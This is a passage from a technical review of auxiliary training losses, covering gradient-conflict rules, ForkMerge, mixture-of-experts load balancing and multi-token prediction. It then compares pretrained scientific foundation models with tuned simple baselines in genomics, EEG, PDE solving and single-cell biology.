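Pretraining on bracket sequences or random pixels only sets a model's initial weights. An auxiliary task continues to influence the weights during target training, for as long as its loss is added to the target loss. Developers usually train one shared network with a separate output layer for each task and discard the auxiliary output layer afterwards.

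### How the weight moves the minimum

The joint loss is

L(θ) = L_target(θ) + λ × L_aux(θ)

where λ is the weight of the auxiliary task. As in the earlier one-weight example, the minimum of this sum usually lies away from the target's own minimum. For a single weight and a small λ,

shift of the minimum ≈ −λ × a / s

added target loss ≈ ½ × λ² × a² / s

where a is the slope of the auxiliary loss at the target's minimum and s is the curvature of the target loss. In that example, a is 2 and s is 1, so a λ of 0.1 moves the minimum by about 0.2 and adds about 0.02 to the target loss, close to the exact figures. Halving λ cuts the added loss to a quarter. A small weight on an imperfect auxiliary task therefore costs little, and the features it helps the network learn may be worth more.

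### Conflicting gradients

When a model has several weights, the gradients of two tasks can partly oppose each other. Suppose that at one training step the target gradient is (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative.

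A small step with learning rate η changes the target loss by −η times the first component of the combined gradient.

| λ | Combined gradient | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −η |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.4η |
| 2 | (−0.2, 1.6) | +0.2η |

With equal weights, the target loss still falls, but only 40% as fast as it would without the auxiliary task. It stops falling when the auxiliary weight λ reaches about 1.67, and at double weight it rises. Doubling the length of the auxiliary gradient has the same effect as doubling λ. Because gradient lengths change during training, a weight that is safe at the start may not be safe later.

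### Using the auxiliary gradient only when it agrees

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed checking the cosine between the target and auxiliary gradients at every step. Their rule uses the sum of the two gradients to update the shared weights, unless the cosine is negative, in which case it uses only the target gradient. In the example above, this rule drops the auxiliary task, and the target loss falls by η. Another version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine when the cosine is positive.

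Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, training under this rule converges to a local minimum of the target loss. The term that the rule adds to the target gradient never moves the weights in a direction that increases the target loss, so it can't keep training from reaching the target's minimum. In the one-weight example, the slopes of the two losses have opposite signs everywhere between 0 and 2, so the rule ignores the auxiliary loss there and training continues to 2 instead of stopping at 1.

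The proof doesn't show that the rule speeds up training, and the paper includes a case where it slows training down. An auxiliary gradient parallel to the target gradient isn't especially useful either, because adding it only lengthens the step. The proof also covers only the training loss, not how well the network does on new cases.

In one experiment, the target task was to read ordinary handwritten digits, and the auxiliary task was to read the same digits after rotation. The table gives the error on new, unrotated digits, averaged over ten runs.

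| Rotation in the auxiliary task | Target alone | Joint training, equal weights | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2.15% | 2.36% | 2.10% |
| 90° | 2.17% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| 135° | 2.11% | 2.50% | 2.37% |
| 180° | 2.20% | 2.23% | 2.21% |

The rule did better than equal weighting in every row, but at 135° it undid only a third of the harm. At 45° it also did better than training on the target alone, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

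Another test used pairs of ImageNet classes. The target task was to tell one class from everything else, and the auxiliary task was to do the same for the other class. For similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, the auxiliary task sped up early training but hardly changed the final accuracy. For unrelated classes, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, joint training was worse throughout than training on the target alone. The rule eventually brought accuracy back to the target-only level, but it didn't block the auxiliary task effectively until about step 15,000. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so the sign of the cosine is often unreliable.

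### A teacher that helps early and hurts later

A fixed λ is poorly suited to an auxiliary task whose usefulness changes during training. Du and colleagues created such a case with agents that search for rewards on a 15 × 15 grid. They trained a teacher in grids with rewards worth 5 and 10 points, removed the 10-point rewards, and trained a student in the altered grids. The student's auxiliary task was to imitate the teacher. Imitation helps the student learn to navigate early in training but harms it later, because the teacher heads for rewards that are no longer there.

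Students that only imitated the teacher scored an average of 0 points after 10,000 steps, across 1,000 pairs of grids. Those that learned only from rewards averaged slightly above 1, and those trained on the sum of the two losses averaged about 1. Students trained with the agreement rule averaged 3 points and matched the final score of reward-only training in a third of the steps.

When the student's grid was identical to the teacher's, the teacher was right everywhere, and the rule did worse than simply adding the losses because noise in the gradients made it discard useful guidance. The rule therefore protects against a misleading auxiliary task but hurts performance when the task is good throughout.

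The same pattern appeared in the Atari game Breakout with a half-trained teacher. Imitating the teacher helped the student learn quickly at first, but when imitation had a constant weight, the student levelled off well below what it could reach without the teacher. Switching imitation off once the cosine fell below a threshold preserved the fast start and let the student keep improving.

### Conflict as regularisation

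The agreement rule treats an auxiliary gradient as harmful if it opposes the target gradient on the training data. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on DomainNet, which contains pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, including paintings and quick sketches. They took a network from the middle of training, applied one joint step with various values of λ, and compared the cosine between the two gradients with the change in performance on validation data, which the network had not trained on. The cosine and the change in performance were only weakly related, and the harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed closely. They found the same when they replaced the auxiliary task with weight decay.

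Weight decay is an example of useful conflict, since it often opposes the target gradient but reduces overfitting. In the one-weight example, suppose the loss on a small sample is ½(θ − 2)² and the true loss on future cases is ½(θ − 1.8)². Training on the sample alone ends at 2, with a true loss of 0.02. Adding ½θ² with a weight of 0.1 moves the end point to 1.82 and cuts the true loss to about 0.0002. The slopes of the sample loss and the auxiliary loss conflict everywhere between 0 and 2, so under the agreement rule the auxiliary loss would have been dropped and training would have ended at 2.

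With a weight of 1, the same auxiliary loss moves the end point to 1, where the true loss is 0.32. Jiang and colleagues call this weak negative transfer because a smaller weight would avoid it. If the true minimum were at 2.1, every positive weight would raise the true loss, which they call strong negative transfer.

In these experiments, harm was more likely when the auxiliary data moved the training mixture further from the target's test data. When the target was paintings, adding a small share of images in other styles brought the mixture closer to the test data, but larger shares moved it further away. When the target was quick sketches, any share moved it further away.

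The evidence on gradients comes from single steps and two target styles, and an auxiliary task may have different effects over thousands of steps. Still, this evidence shows that an auxiliary task doesn't necessarily harm the target when the cosine between their gradients is negative.

### Selecting by validation results

Jiang and colleagues propose ForkMerge, a method that evaluates the auxiliary task by its effect on validation performance. At regular intervals it makes two copies of the network, then trains one on the target alone and the other on both tasks. It then tries weighted averages of the two sets of weights, keeps the average with the best validation result, and restarts both copies from it.

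After a single training step, giving the joint copy a share λ in the average is exactly the same as having taken a joint step with weight λ:

(1 − λ)(θ − ηg_t) + λ(θ − η(g_t + g_a)) = θ − η(g_t + λg_a)

where g_t and g_a are the target and auxiliary gradients. Over many steps the equality is only approximate, and the method relies on there being no barrier between the two copies. If the best share is zero, the auxiliary task has no effect in that round.

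The table gives accuracy on DomainNet, with each style in turn as the target and the other five as the auxiliary task.

| Method | Clip art | Quick sketches | Average of six styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 77.6% | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Joint training, equal weights | 78.0% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| Agreement rule | 74.6% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| Joint training, then fine-tuning on the target | 78.7% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
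| ForkMerge | 79.9% | 73.0% | 71.1% |

The agreement rule did worse on average than equal weighting and far worse than ignoring the auxiliary task. Training jointly and then fine-tuning on the target scored within a point of ForkMerge, so on this dataset most of the harm came from keeping the auxiliary loss until the end of training.

ForkMerge trains two copies of the model and needs enough labelled validation data to choose between averages of them. In this experiment, the validation data came from half of the original test set, and a developer with few labels may have nothing comparable. Simpler methods also gave much of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labels, self-supervised auxiliary tasks cut the error from 20.3% to 15.7% with equal weights and to 15.0% with the agreement rule. The best fixed weight found by a search reached 13.8%, and ForkMerge reached 13.1%.

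Removing conflict between the auxiliary and target gradients can still help. Hu, Chen and colleagues (*Gradient Remedy for Multi-Task Learning in End-to-End Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, 2023) trained a speech recogniser on very noisy radio recordings, with noise removal as the auxiliary task. The same network had a word error rate of 53.1% with the recognition loss alone and 51.8% with both losses. Removing the conflicting part of the auxiliary gradient lowered the error rate to 50.5%.

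The full method of Hu and colleagues reached 47.0%. It turns a conflicting auxiliary gradient towards the target gradient, and shrinks it if it is more than five times as long. In the two-weight example, it would change (−0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.8), which is the same as adding 1.4 times the target gradient. So part of the improvement may come from giving the target more influence over each step.

### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

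Many large language models are trained with an auxiliary balancing loss, which spreads tokens more evenly across parts of the network and has little to do with language. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each of the main layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Without some control, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the processors that hold them sit idle. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on such models, reports that quality was much worse without any balancing loss.

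The usual balancing loss is

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives, P_i is the average probability the router gives it, and α is the weight of the loss. The shares are counts with no usable slope, so the gradient acts through the probabilities and lowers them most for the busiest experts. Leaving out α, the loss is 1 when the load is perfectly even and N when one expert receives every token with certainty.

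The formula is itself a proxy for balance. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that even routing doesn't minimise it. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two experts, and a third token has 0 and 1. If each token goes to the expert with the higher probability, the first expert receives two thirds of the tokens, yet the loss is 0.89, lower than the value of 1 for even routing.

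In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a large weight α on the load-balancing loss made the language model worse, while a small one left the load uneven. They replaced the loss with a bias for each expert, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but not when weighting their outputs. After each batch, they lower the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raise that of underloaded experts by the same amount, so balancing adds no gradient of its own. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 and the busiest expert's excess load from 72% to 4%. With 3 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 7.97 to 7.92.

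That comparison changed the scope of the balancing as well as the source of the gradient. The old loss penalised imbalance within each sequence of text, while the biases are adjusted to balance load over a whole batch. If a sequence is all computer code, balancing within it forces the router to spread code over every expert, so no expert can specialise in it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) separates the two changes in a model with 1 billion parameters. The validation loss was 2.258 with a balancing loss for each sequence, and 2.253 with either biases or a balancing loss for the whole batch.

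Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of 3.4 billion parameters.

| Balancing method | Sequences it balances over | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 4 | 8.167 |
| Auxiliary loss | 512 | 8.038 |
| Biases | 4 | 8.521 |
| Biases | 512 | 8.080 |

The span of text used to measure the load mattered more than the method. Measuring the load on a small random sample of tokens from the whole batch gave a perplexity of 8.041, so the benefit came almost entirely from the variety of the text, not the larger number of tokens. Reducing the weight of the four-sequence loss to a half or an eighth left perplexity at about 8.16, so in this experiment measuring the load across the whole batch worked much better than reducing the loss's weight.

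The poor auxiliary loss also had a lasting effect when it was used only early in training. In a longer run of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 when the loss covered two sequences throughout and 7.199 when it covered 512 throughout. Switching from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, so more than 40% of the increase in perplexity remained. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing choices settling early. A rule that drops an auxiliary task once it becomes harmful may therefore act too late.

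Recent models often combine biases with a balancing loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss a weight of 0.0001 and uses it to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the same combination with a weight of 0.0005. The model's developers found that routing could become unstable late in training, so they gradually reduce the size of the bias updates. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also says that biases are insufficient on their own and work better with a low-weight loss. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes another recent design, quantile balancing, which calculates each bias directly from the distribution of router scores. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still calls the auxiliary loss the dominant approach.

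### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction, a language model has extra output layers that predict the tokens after the next one, which may lead the shared network to plan further ahead. After training, developers can discard the extra layers or use them to speed up text generation by drafting several tokens at once.

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained models of six sizes on code. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

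| Parameters | Next token only | Next four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| 3 billion | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| 13 billion | 26.0% | 30.5% |

The auxiliary task hurt the two smallest models and helped the larger ones. Part of the harm may come from how Gloeckle and colleagues kept the number of parameters equal. They removed a layer from the shared network for each extra output layer, which removes a larger share of a small model's depth.

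The results on ordinary text were less favourable. At 7 billion parameters, predicting two tokens made no difference to scores on a set of standard benchmarks, and predicting four lowered them slightly. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, two-token prediction was clearly ahead after 200 billion tokens of training but behind after 500 billion, the same pattern as with the teacher in the grid. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary task speeds up the learning of multi-step reasoning but hurts performance once the model has learned it.

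DeepSeek's version predicts one extra token and adds a module for it without shrinking the main network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares models with and without this module.

| Measure | 15.7 billion parameters, without / with | 228.7 billion parameters, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss (bits per byte) | 0.729 / 0.729 | 0.658 / 0.657 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7% / 26.8% | 44.5% / 53.7% |
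| GSM8K (mathematics) | 25.4% / 31.4% | 72.3% / 74.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.0% / 53.3% | 67.5% / 66.6% |

The next-token loss hardly changed, but most benchmark scores rose, so measuring only this loss would have missed the benefit. The 9-point gain on HumanEval amounts to only about 15 of its 164 problems. Both models trained on the same amount of text, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the comparison leaves out the extra training time the module needs.

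DeepSeek-V3 weighted the extra prediction at 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* makes the same reduction when the learning rate starts to fall. This schedule suits a task that is more useful early in training. According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), GLM, LongCat, Qwen3-Next and other model families have adopted DeepSeek's design. Another reason to use the design is faster generation. In DeepSeek-V3, the drafted second token was acceptable 85–90% of the time, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

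For small models, the evidence is still mostly unfavourable. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on a Korean language model, compared the two objectives under identical conditions on 60 billion tokens of English web text. Ordinary next-token prediction did better overall, with clear leads in school science and reading comprehension. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) also describes the benefit for smaller models as limited.

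Changing the number of tokens a model predicts over the course of training can help. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, started small models on the next token and gradually added later ones. This improved next-token performance and kept the faster generation that multi-token prediction allows. Starting with several tokens and ending with one improved next-token performance even more but lost the gain in speed, because the extra output layers were no longer being trained at the end.

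Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) argue in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that predicting the exact later tokens is too difficult to be a good auxiliary task. They use an easier one, training models to rank tokens by how soon they will appear, which needs only one extra output layer. At 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, models trained this way did better overall on nine benchmarks than models trained with next-token prediction alone or with either version of multi-token prediction.

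## Comparisons of pretrained models with simple baselines in scientific fields

Scientists often adapt a model that another team has pretrained on a large collection of DNA sequences, satellite images or brain recordings. Researchers call these general-purpose models foundation models. Comparing them with simpler methods shows whether they are worth using, but seldom why one method does better, because the methods usually differ in architecture, size and tuning as well as in pretraining.

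### Tuned baselines in genomics, satellite imaging and time series

In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared foundation models with stronger baselines on more than fifty tasks in three fields. The baselines were carefully tuned supervised models trained only on the target data.

DASHA is an automatic procedure for designing and training networks on DNA data and satellite images. It starts from a standard convolutional network and chooses, for each layer, how many neighbouring inputs a filter covers and how far apart those inputs are. A second search picks the training settings. If there are several candidate networks, DASHA keeps the one that does best on validation data. The whole procedure never took much more computation than fine-tuning a foundation model.

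For time series, they used autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last p values:

x_t = c + a₁x_(t−1) + a₂x_(t−2) + … + a_p x_(t−p)

Most automatic forecasting software tries values of p only up to about 5. Xu and colleagues usually allowed values up to 512 and chose p with a statistical criterion that penalises extra weights.

| Field and measure | Standard baseline | Tuned baseline | Best foundation model |
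|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, average score on 18 tasks | 0.694 (wide ResNet) | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images, average score on 9 tasks | 74.0 (wide ResNet) | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| Time series, average error on 28 tasks (lower is better) | 0.896 (Auto-ARIMA) | 0.551 | 0.538 |

In genomics, the best foundation model beat the standard network by 0.031 but lost to the tuned one by 0.036, mostly because the tuned network did so well on a group of tasks that involve predicting chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around. In the other two fields, the best foundation model kept a small lead over the tuned baseline. The time-series baseline had at most 513 weights, while the model that beat it had 5 million. Most of the baseline's improvement over Auto-ARIMA came from using more past values, since autoregression with a long lookback and no other tuning already had an error of 0.556.

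The comparison may be a little unfair to the satellite models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves, and on older benchmarks they consistently got lower scores than the original papers reported. DASHA also fits its architecture to each task, which a pretrained network can't do. The results are therefore a good guide to which method to use, but they don't show how pretraining affected any particular network.

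These comparisons also describe models from 2024. *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction*, a review of methods for judging genetic variants, still considers genomic foundation models attractive where labels are scarce, and notes that larger ones often gain more from fine-tuning. That doesn't establish that a newer model would beat a tuned convolutional network.

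### How the advantage changes with target data

If scarce labels are the main reason to use a foundation model, tests on full datasets understate its value. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with a fifth of the target data. In satellite imaging and time series, only one foundation model beat the baseline in each field. In genomics, two of the three foundation models did, and the best of them had done worst on the full data.

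The evidence from molecules is clearer. In *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) pretrained a network with GraphMAE, which hides the types of some atoms in a molecule and trains the network to fill them in. They fine-tuned it to predict properties such as biological activity, using nine different fractions of three datasets, and compared it with a network trained from scratch. Both networks' scores roughly followed a power law, δ × n^α, where n is the number of target examples. Pretraining raised the starting level, δ, but lowered the exponent, α, so the network trained from scratch improved faster. On one dataset, PCBA, the network trained from scratch overtook the pretrained one at about 40,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that ossification is the cause, as in the small language models trained on Python.

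Small changes in either curve can move such a crossover a long way. Suppose pretraining raises the score by 20% at 1,000 examples and lowers the exponent by 0.05. The curves then cross at 1,000 × 1.2²⁰, or about 38,000 examples. If the initial advantage is 30%, they cross at about 190,000. The figure of 40,000 is therefore weak evidence about other molecular tasks, just as the threshold on COCO changed with the detector. Chen and colleagues also used the same training settings for both networks, although a pretrained network may need a lower learning rate.

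### Lower pretraining loss and worse EEG models

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes ten EEG models with 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters. Their proxy task was to fill in hidden parts of a recording that a separate network had translated into a set of codes. The researchers pretrained the models on three collections of recordings, named Quark, Atom and Molecule, and tested them on 23 tasks, such as recognising sleep stages or imagined movements.

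In two of the models, accuracy fell during the later part of pretraining while the pretraining loss was still improving.

| Model and passes through the data | Pretraining loss | Accuracy after full fine-tuning | Accuracy with frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom-L, 29 → 49 | 6.214 → 6.079 | 59.05% → 57.07% | 54.09% → 53.53% |
| Molecule-B, 9 → 49 | 8.322 → 7.949 | – | 52.98% → 51.71% |

The team chose the 59.05% checkpoint because it scored highest on these same tasks, so part of the two-point drop is probably due to chance. But a third model, Molecule-L, also lost about two points, and its accuracy fell on 16 of the 23 tasks.

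The last column helps to explain the decline. Fragility, the main explanation for catastrophic overtraining in language models, can't account for a drop with frozen features, because the weights don't change. The features themselves must have become less useful for these tasks. In Atom-L, the drop was smaller with frozen features than after fine-tuning, so fragility may still account for some of the additional drop after fine-tuning.

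However, a model's performance with frozen features does not reliably predict its performance after fine-tuning. Of the 325 pairs of pretrained models, 80 ranked in the opposite order in the two tests.

Pretraining on more recordings didn't always help either. After fine-tuning, Molecule-B scored 56.35% when pretrained on a fifth of its collection and 55.34% when pretrained on all of it. The variety of the recordings seems to have mattered more than the number of hours. A small model reached 54.54% when pretrained on about 5,000 hours from the Atom collection, which draws on 521 datasets, but 52.91% with Quark's 25,000 hours from nine datasets. These runs also differed in the number of training steps and in how the data was prepared.

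Whether pretraining looks worthwhile depends on the baseline. The smallest LaBraM network reached 44.70% when trained from random weights and between 52.91% and 55.34% with pretraining. EEGNet and EEGConformer, two small networks designed for EEG, are harder to beat. The team used the better of the two on each task as its reference. The original LaBraM beat that reference on 10 of the 23 tasks, the best models from other teams on 12, and Atom-L and Molecule-H on 16. Newer models therefore do better than the reference on most tasks, but a small network trained from scratch is still better on about a quarter of them. Choosing the better of two networks by their test scores favours the small networks, while the limit of 40 training windows per person and class favours the pretrained ones.

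### Proxy scores for abnormal machine sounds

Factories can easily record healthy machines but rarely have recordings of machines breaking down, so developers of fault detectors have to train on proxy tasks that need only normal sounds. *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (Shin and Lee, 2026) compares five families of proxy tasks on nine types of machine: reconstructing a sound from a compressed version, identifying the individual machine, separating a machine's sound from background noise, matching altered copies of a recording, and pretraining on general audio.

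They tested whether the model with the best proxy score in each family of models also detected faults best. They froze each model and measured how often a simple classifier scored an abnormal sound higher than a normal one, where chance is 50%.

| Model | Proxy score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Noise separation, 1 processing block | 3.08 dB | 70.2% |
| Noise separation, 4 blocks | 2.57 dB | 74.2% |
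| General audio, CED-base | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| General audio, BEATs-iter3+ | 48.6% | 77.6% |
| Naming machines, ArcFace loss | 96.6% | 66.5% |
| Naming machines, cross-entropy loss | 97.0% | 74.7% |

None of the 21 correlations tested between proxy score and detection remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Each family had at most ten models, so only a very strong correlation could have remained significant, and the proxy scores for naming machines differed by at most 1.4 points. The reversals in the table are better evidence. An engineer who chose the general-audio model with the highest proxy score would have lost almost 19 points in detection.

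The last two rows resemble what Kornblith and colleagues found with ImageNet. ArcFace trains the network to give recordings of the same machine more similar features, which probably removes the small differences that indicate a fault.

A proxy can be useful even if its score is a poor guide. When Shin and Lee gave four of the families the same type of network, the task of naming machines, trained with the cross-entropy loss, did best on all three detection measures. The ranking also depends on the network, since noise separation did better than naming machines on two of the three measures when each family used its usual network.

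### Pretraining on related equations

A partial differential equation describes how quantities such as heat or the speed of a fluid change over space and time. A neural solver learns from example solutions, called trajectories, to predict the next state from the current one. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, Farazpay and Bora kept the network and the amount of pretraining fixed and changed only what the network learned first, so their test comes closer than most to isolating a cause. In the experiment with 16 target trajectories, pretraining on related equations doubled the error.

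The target was one of three equations: Burgers (waves steepening into shocks), KdV (waves in shallow water), or Allen–Cahn (a mixture separating into two phases). The table gives the error after fine-tuning on 16 trajectories.

| Pretraining data | Burgers | KdV | Allen–Cahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.094 | 0.427 | 0.055 |
| Four other equations | 0.186 | 0.473 | 0.185 |
| A smooth random operator | 0.088 | 0.428 | 0.048 |
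| Smooth inputs with unrelated smooth outputs | 0.79 | 0.797 | 1.184 |
| White noise | 0.95 | 0.994 | 1.370 |

The smooth random operator is a fixed rule that turns one smooth curve into another. It is learnable but has no physical meaning. Pretraining on it made no clear difference for Burgers and KdV and helped slightly for Allen–Cahn, while pretraining on real physics made the results worse for all three. Pretraining on related equations gave a clear benefit only for KdV with a single trajectory, where it cut the error from 0.63 to 0.52, but this advantage had reversed by four trajectories.

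Pretraining on data with no rule to learn did lasting damage. After 16 trajectories, these networks were little better than one that always predicted zero, which would have an error of 1, and for Allen–Cahn they were worse. Pretraining on random pixels had helped Yu and Guth's networks, but only to memorise their training data faster. The harm here looks more like the effect of inherited noise that Yuan and colleagues analysed.

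Farazpay and Bora suggest that pretraining on related physics leaves the network in a region of weight space from which fine-tuning can't easily reach a good solution. Tripling the length of fine-tuning left the error on Burgers' equation at 0.186, which supports this idea. They call it a plausible explanation because they compared errors and didn't examine the shape of the loss between solutions. They used small networks, equations in one spatial dimension and only four source equations, so a model pretrained on a much wider range of physics might behave differently.

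### Single-cell models and linear baselines

A sharp dispute over foundation models concerns gene activity in single cells. Laboratories can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of the cell's other genes changes. Testing every gene, let alone every pair, would be very expensive, so biologists want to predict the results. Developers pretrain models such as scGPT and scFoundation on measurements of millions of cells, then fine-tune them on existing experiments.

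*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple methods. For pairs of genes, the baseline added the effects of changing each gene alone. If a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5.0 in normal cells, 6.0 after switching on gene A and 5.5 after switching on gene B, the baseline predicts 6.5 after switching on both. Every model had a clearly larger error than this baseline on 62 unseen pairs, even though the models had trained on 62 other pairs and the baseline had used no data from pairs.

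For single genes that the models had not seen switched off, the baselines were the average response to all the other genes and a linear model:

predicted activity = G W Pᵀ + b

G contains a short list of numbers describing each measured gene, P contains a similar list for each gene that the experimenters switch off, W is the table of learned weights, and b is the average response. None of the deep networks consistently beat either baseline.

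The descriptions in G and P can come from other sources, so the linear model was also used to test what pretraining had contributed. With G from scGPT or scFoundation, it beat the average response but didn't consistently beat the version that used only the target data. With P from the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell, it consistently did best. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues conclude that pretraining on ordinary cell measurements added little, while pretraining on experiments that switch genes off helped. This looks like the reverse of the result for differential equations, since here the proxy closest to the target was the useful one. One difference is that the linear model takes only a description of each gene from pretraining and fits W to the target data from scratch, while the neural solver had to start from all its pretrained weights.

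Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), all at the drug company Pfizer, report a simple method that outperforms the best deep networks in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. In *PertEval-scFM*, a benchmark of foundation models used without fine-tuning, the models showed limited gains over simple baselines, particularly when the test data differed from the training data.

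### Replies to the single-cell comparisons

One reply is that the usual measures of error don't show whether a prediction is good. Suppose switching off a gene changes the activity of 10 genes out of 1,000 by one unit each. Predicting no change gives an error of √10, or about 3.16, on the distance measure that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used. A model that finds all ten changes but is typically off by 0.1 on every gene has an error of √(1,000 × 0.01), which is also about 3.16.

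*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets by scoring predictions that should do well and predictions that should do badly. Squared error and a popular correlation metric often failed to separate the two. On metrics that did separate them, such as those giving more weight to the genes that respond, deep networks beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model. They beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

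Squared error is also a common training loss, so the same weakness can affect the models themselves. According to *Diversity by Design* (2025), these models tend to predict nearly the same response for every gene because only a small share of genes carry a signal, and models trained on a weighted error perform better. Unweighted squared error was therefore a poor proxy for what biologists want to know.

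Another reply is that the test datasets were too small. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested more than 600 models. On the dataset of gene pairs, they too saw no clear benefit from foundation models. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 genes switched off in each of four cell types, some models clearly beat the baselines. They predicted the effect of switching off a new gene by simply averaging the known effects for the genes most similar to it, so nearly all the differences in performance came from how each model measured similarity.

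The ten best descriptions of genes all came from existing biological knowledge, such as networks of interacting proteins or written summaries of what each gene does. In one type of cell, the best description closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error. Among the models pretrained on cell measurements, scGPT did better than a simple statistical summary of the data, but Geneformer ranked below predicting the average response. Fine-tuning was also unreliable, as one method improved a small cell model and another made it worse. Cole and colleagues blame overfitting to datasets that are still small.

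The two sides agree that pretraining on cell measurements alone gives modest benefits at best on the usual error measures, and that information about how genes affect one another gives larger ones. Later work fits this pattern. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes a study published in May 2026 in which TxPert, a model built around a network of known gene relationships, beat the additive baseline on unseen pairs.

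How accurate these models appear still depends on the measure. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) applied 24 measures to 13 methods on 25 datasets. Predicted and measured gene activity usually had a correlation above 0.95, whichever model made the predictions, because most genes hardly respond to a perturbation. Weak effects were the easiest to predict by that measure, but strong effects were easier by measures that scored only the changes in activity. Fine-tuned foundation models predicted too little variation, and scGPT's predictions moved closer to the overall average the longer it trained. No method reliably predicted responses in a new type of cell. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models beat linear baselines.

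### Weak baselines and publication bias

Developers of a new model have a reason to compare it with weak baselines. Xu and colleagues found that many papers compared foundation models only with other foundation models. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for any unseen gene, which made it easy to beat. Farazpay and Bora cite a 2024 paper by McGreivy and Hakim that attributes overoptimism about neural solvers for fluids to weak baselines and selective reporting.

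Critics of pretrained models also have an incentive to find that simple baselines win, because a century-old method beating a famous model makes a striking paper, while a tie between two well-tuned methods may never be published. Critics can also put the pretrained models at a disadvantage without meaning to. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran the models mostly with default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data. However, they asked the models' developers to check their code, and they kept their original version when one team's correction made its model worse. Cole and colleagues may have the opposite incentive, since they work for GenBio AI, a company that develops foundation models, but the best single source of gene descriptions in their study was a network of interacting proteins, not one of the company's own cell models.

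The number of papers on each side is poor evidence because none of these studies estimates how many comparisons went unpublished. Results that both sides report are more reliable, such as the weak performance of foundation models on the gene-pair dataset. Results that go against a team's interest are also more reliable, such as the EEG developers' report that their own models got worse with further pretraining.

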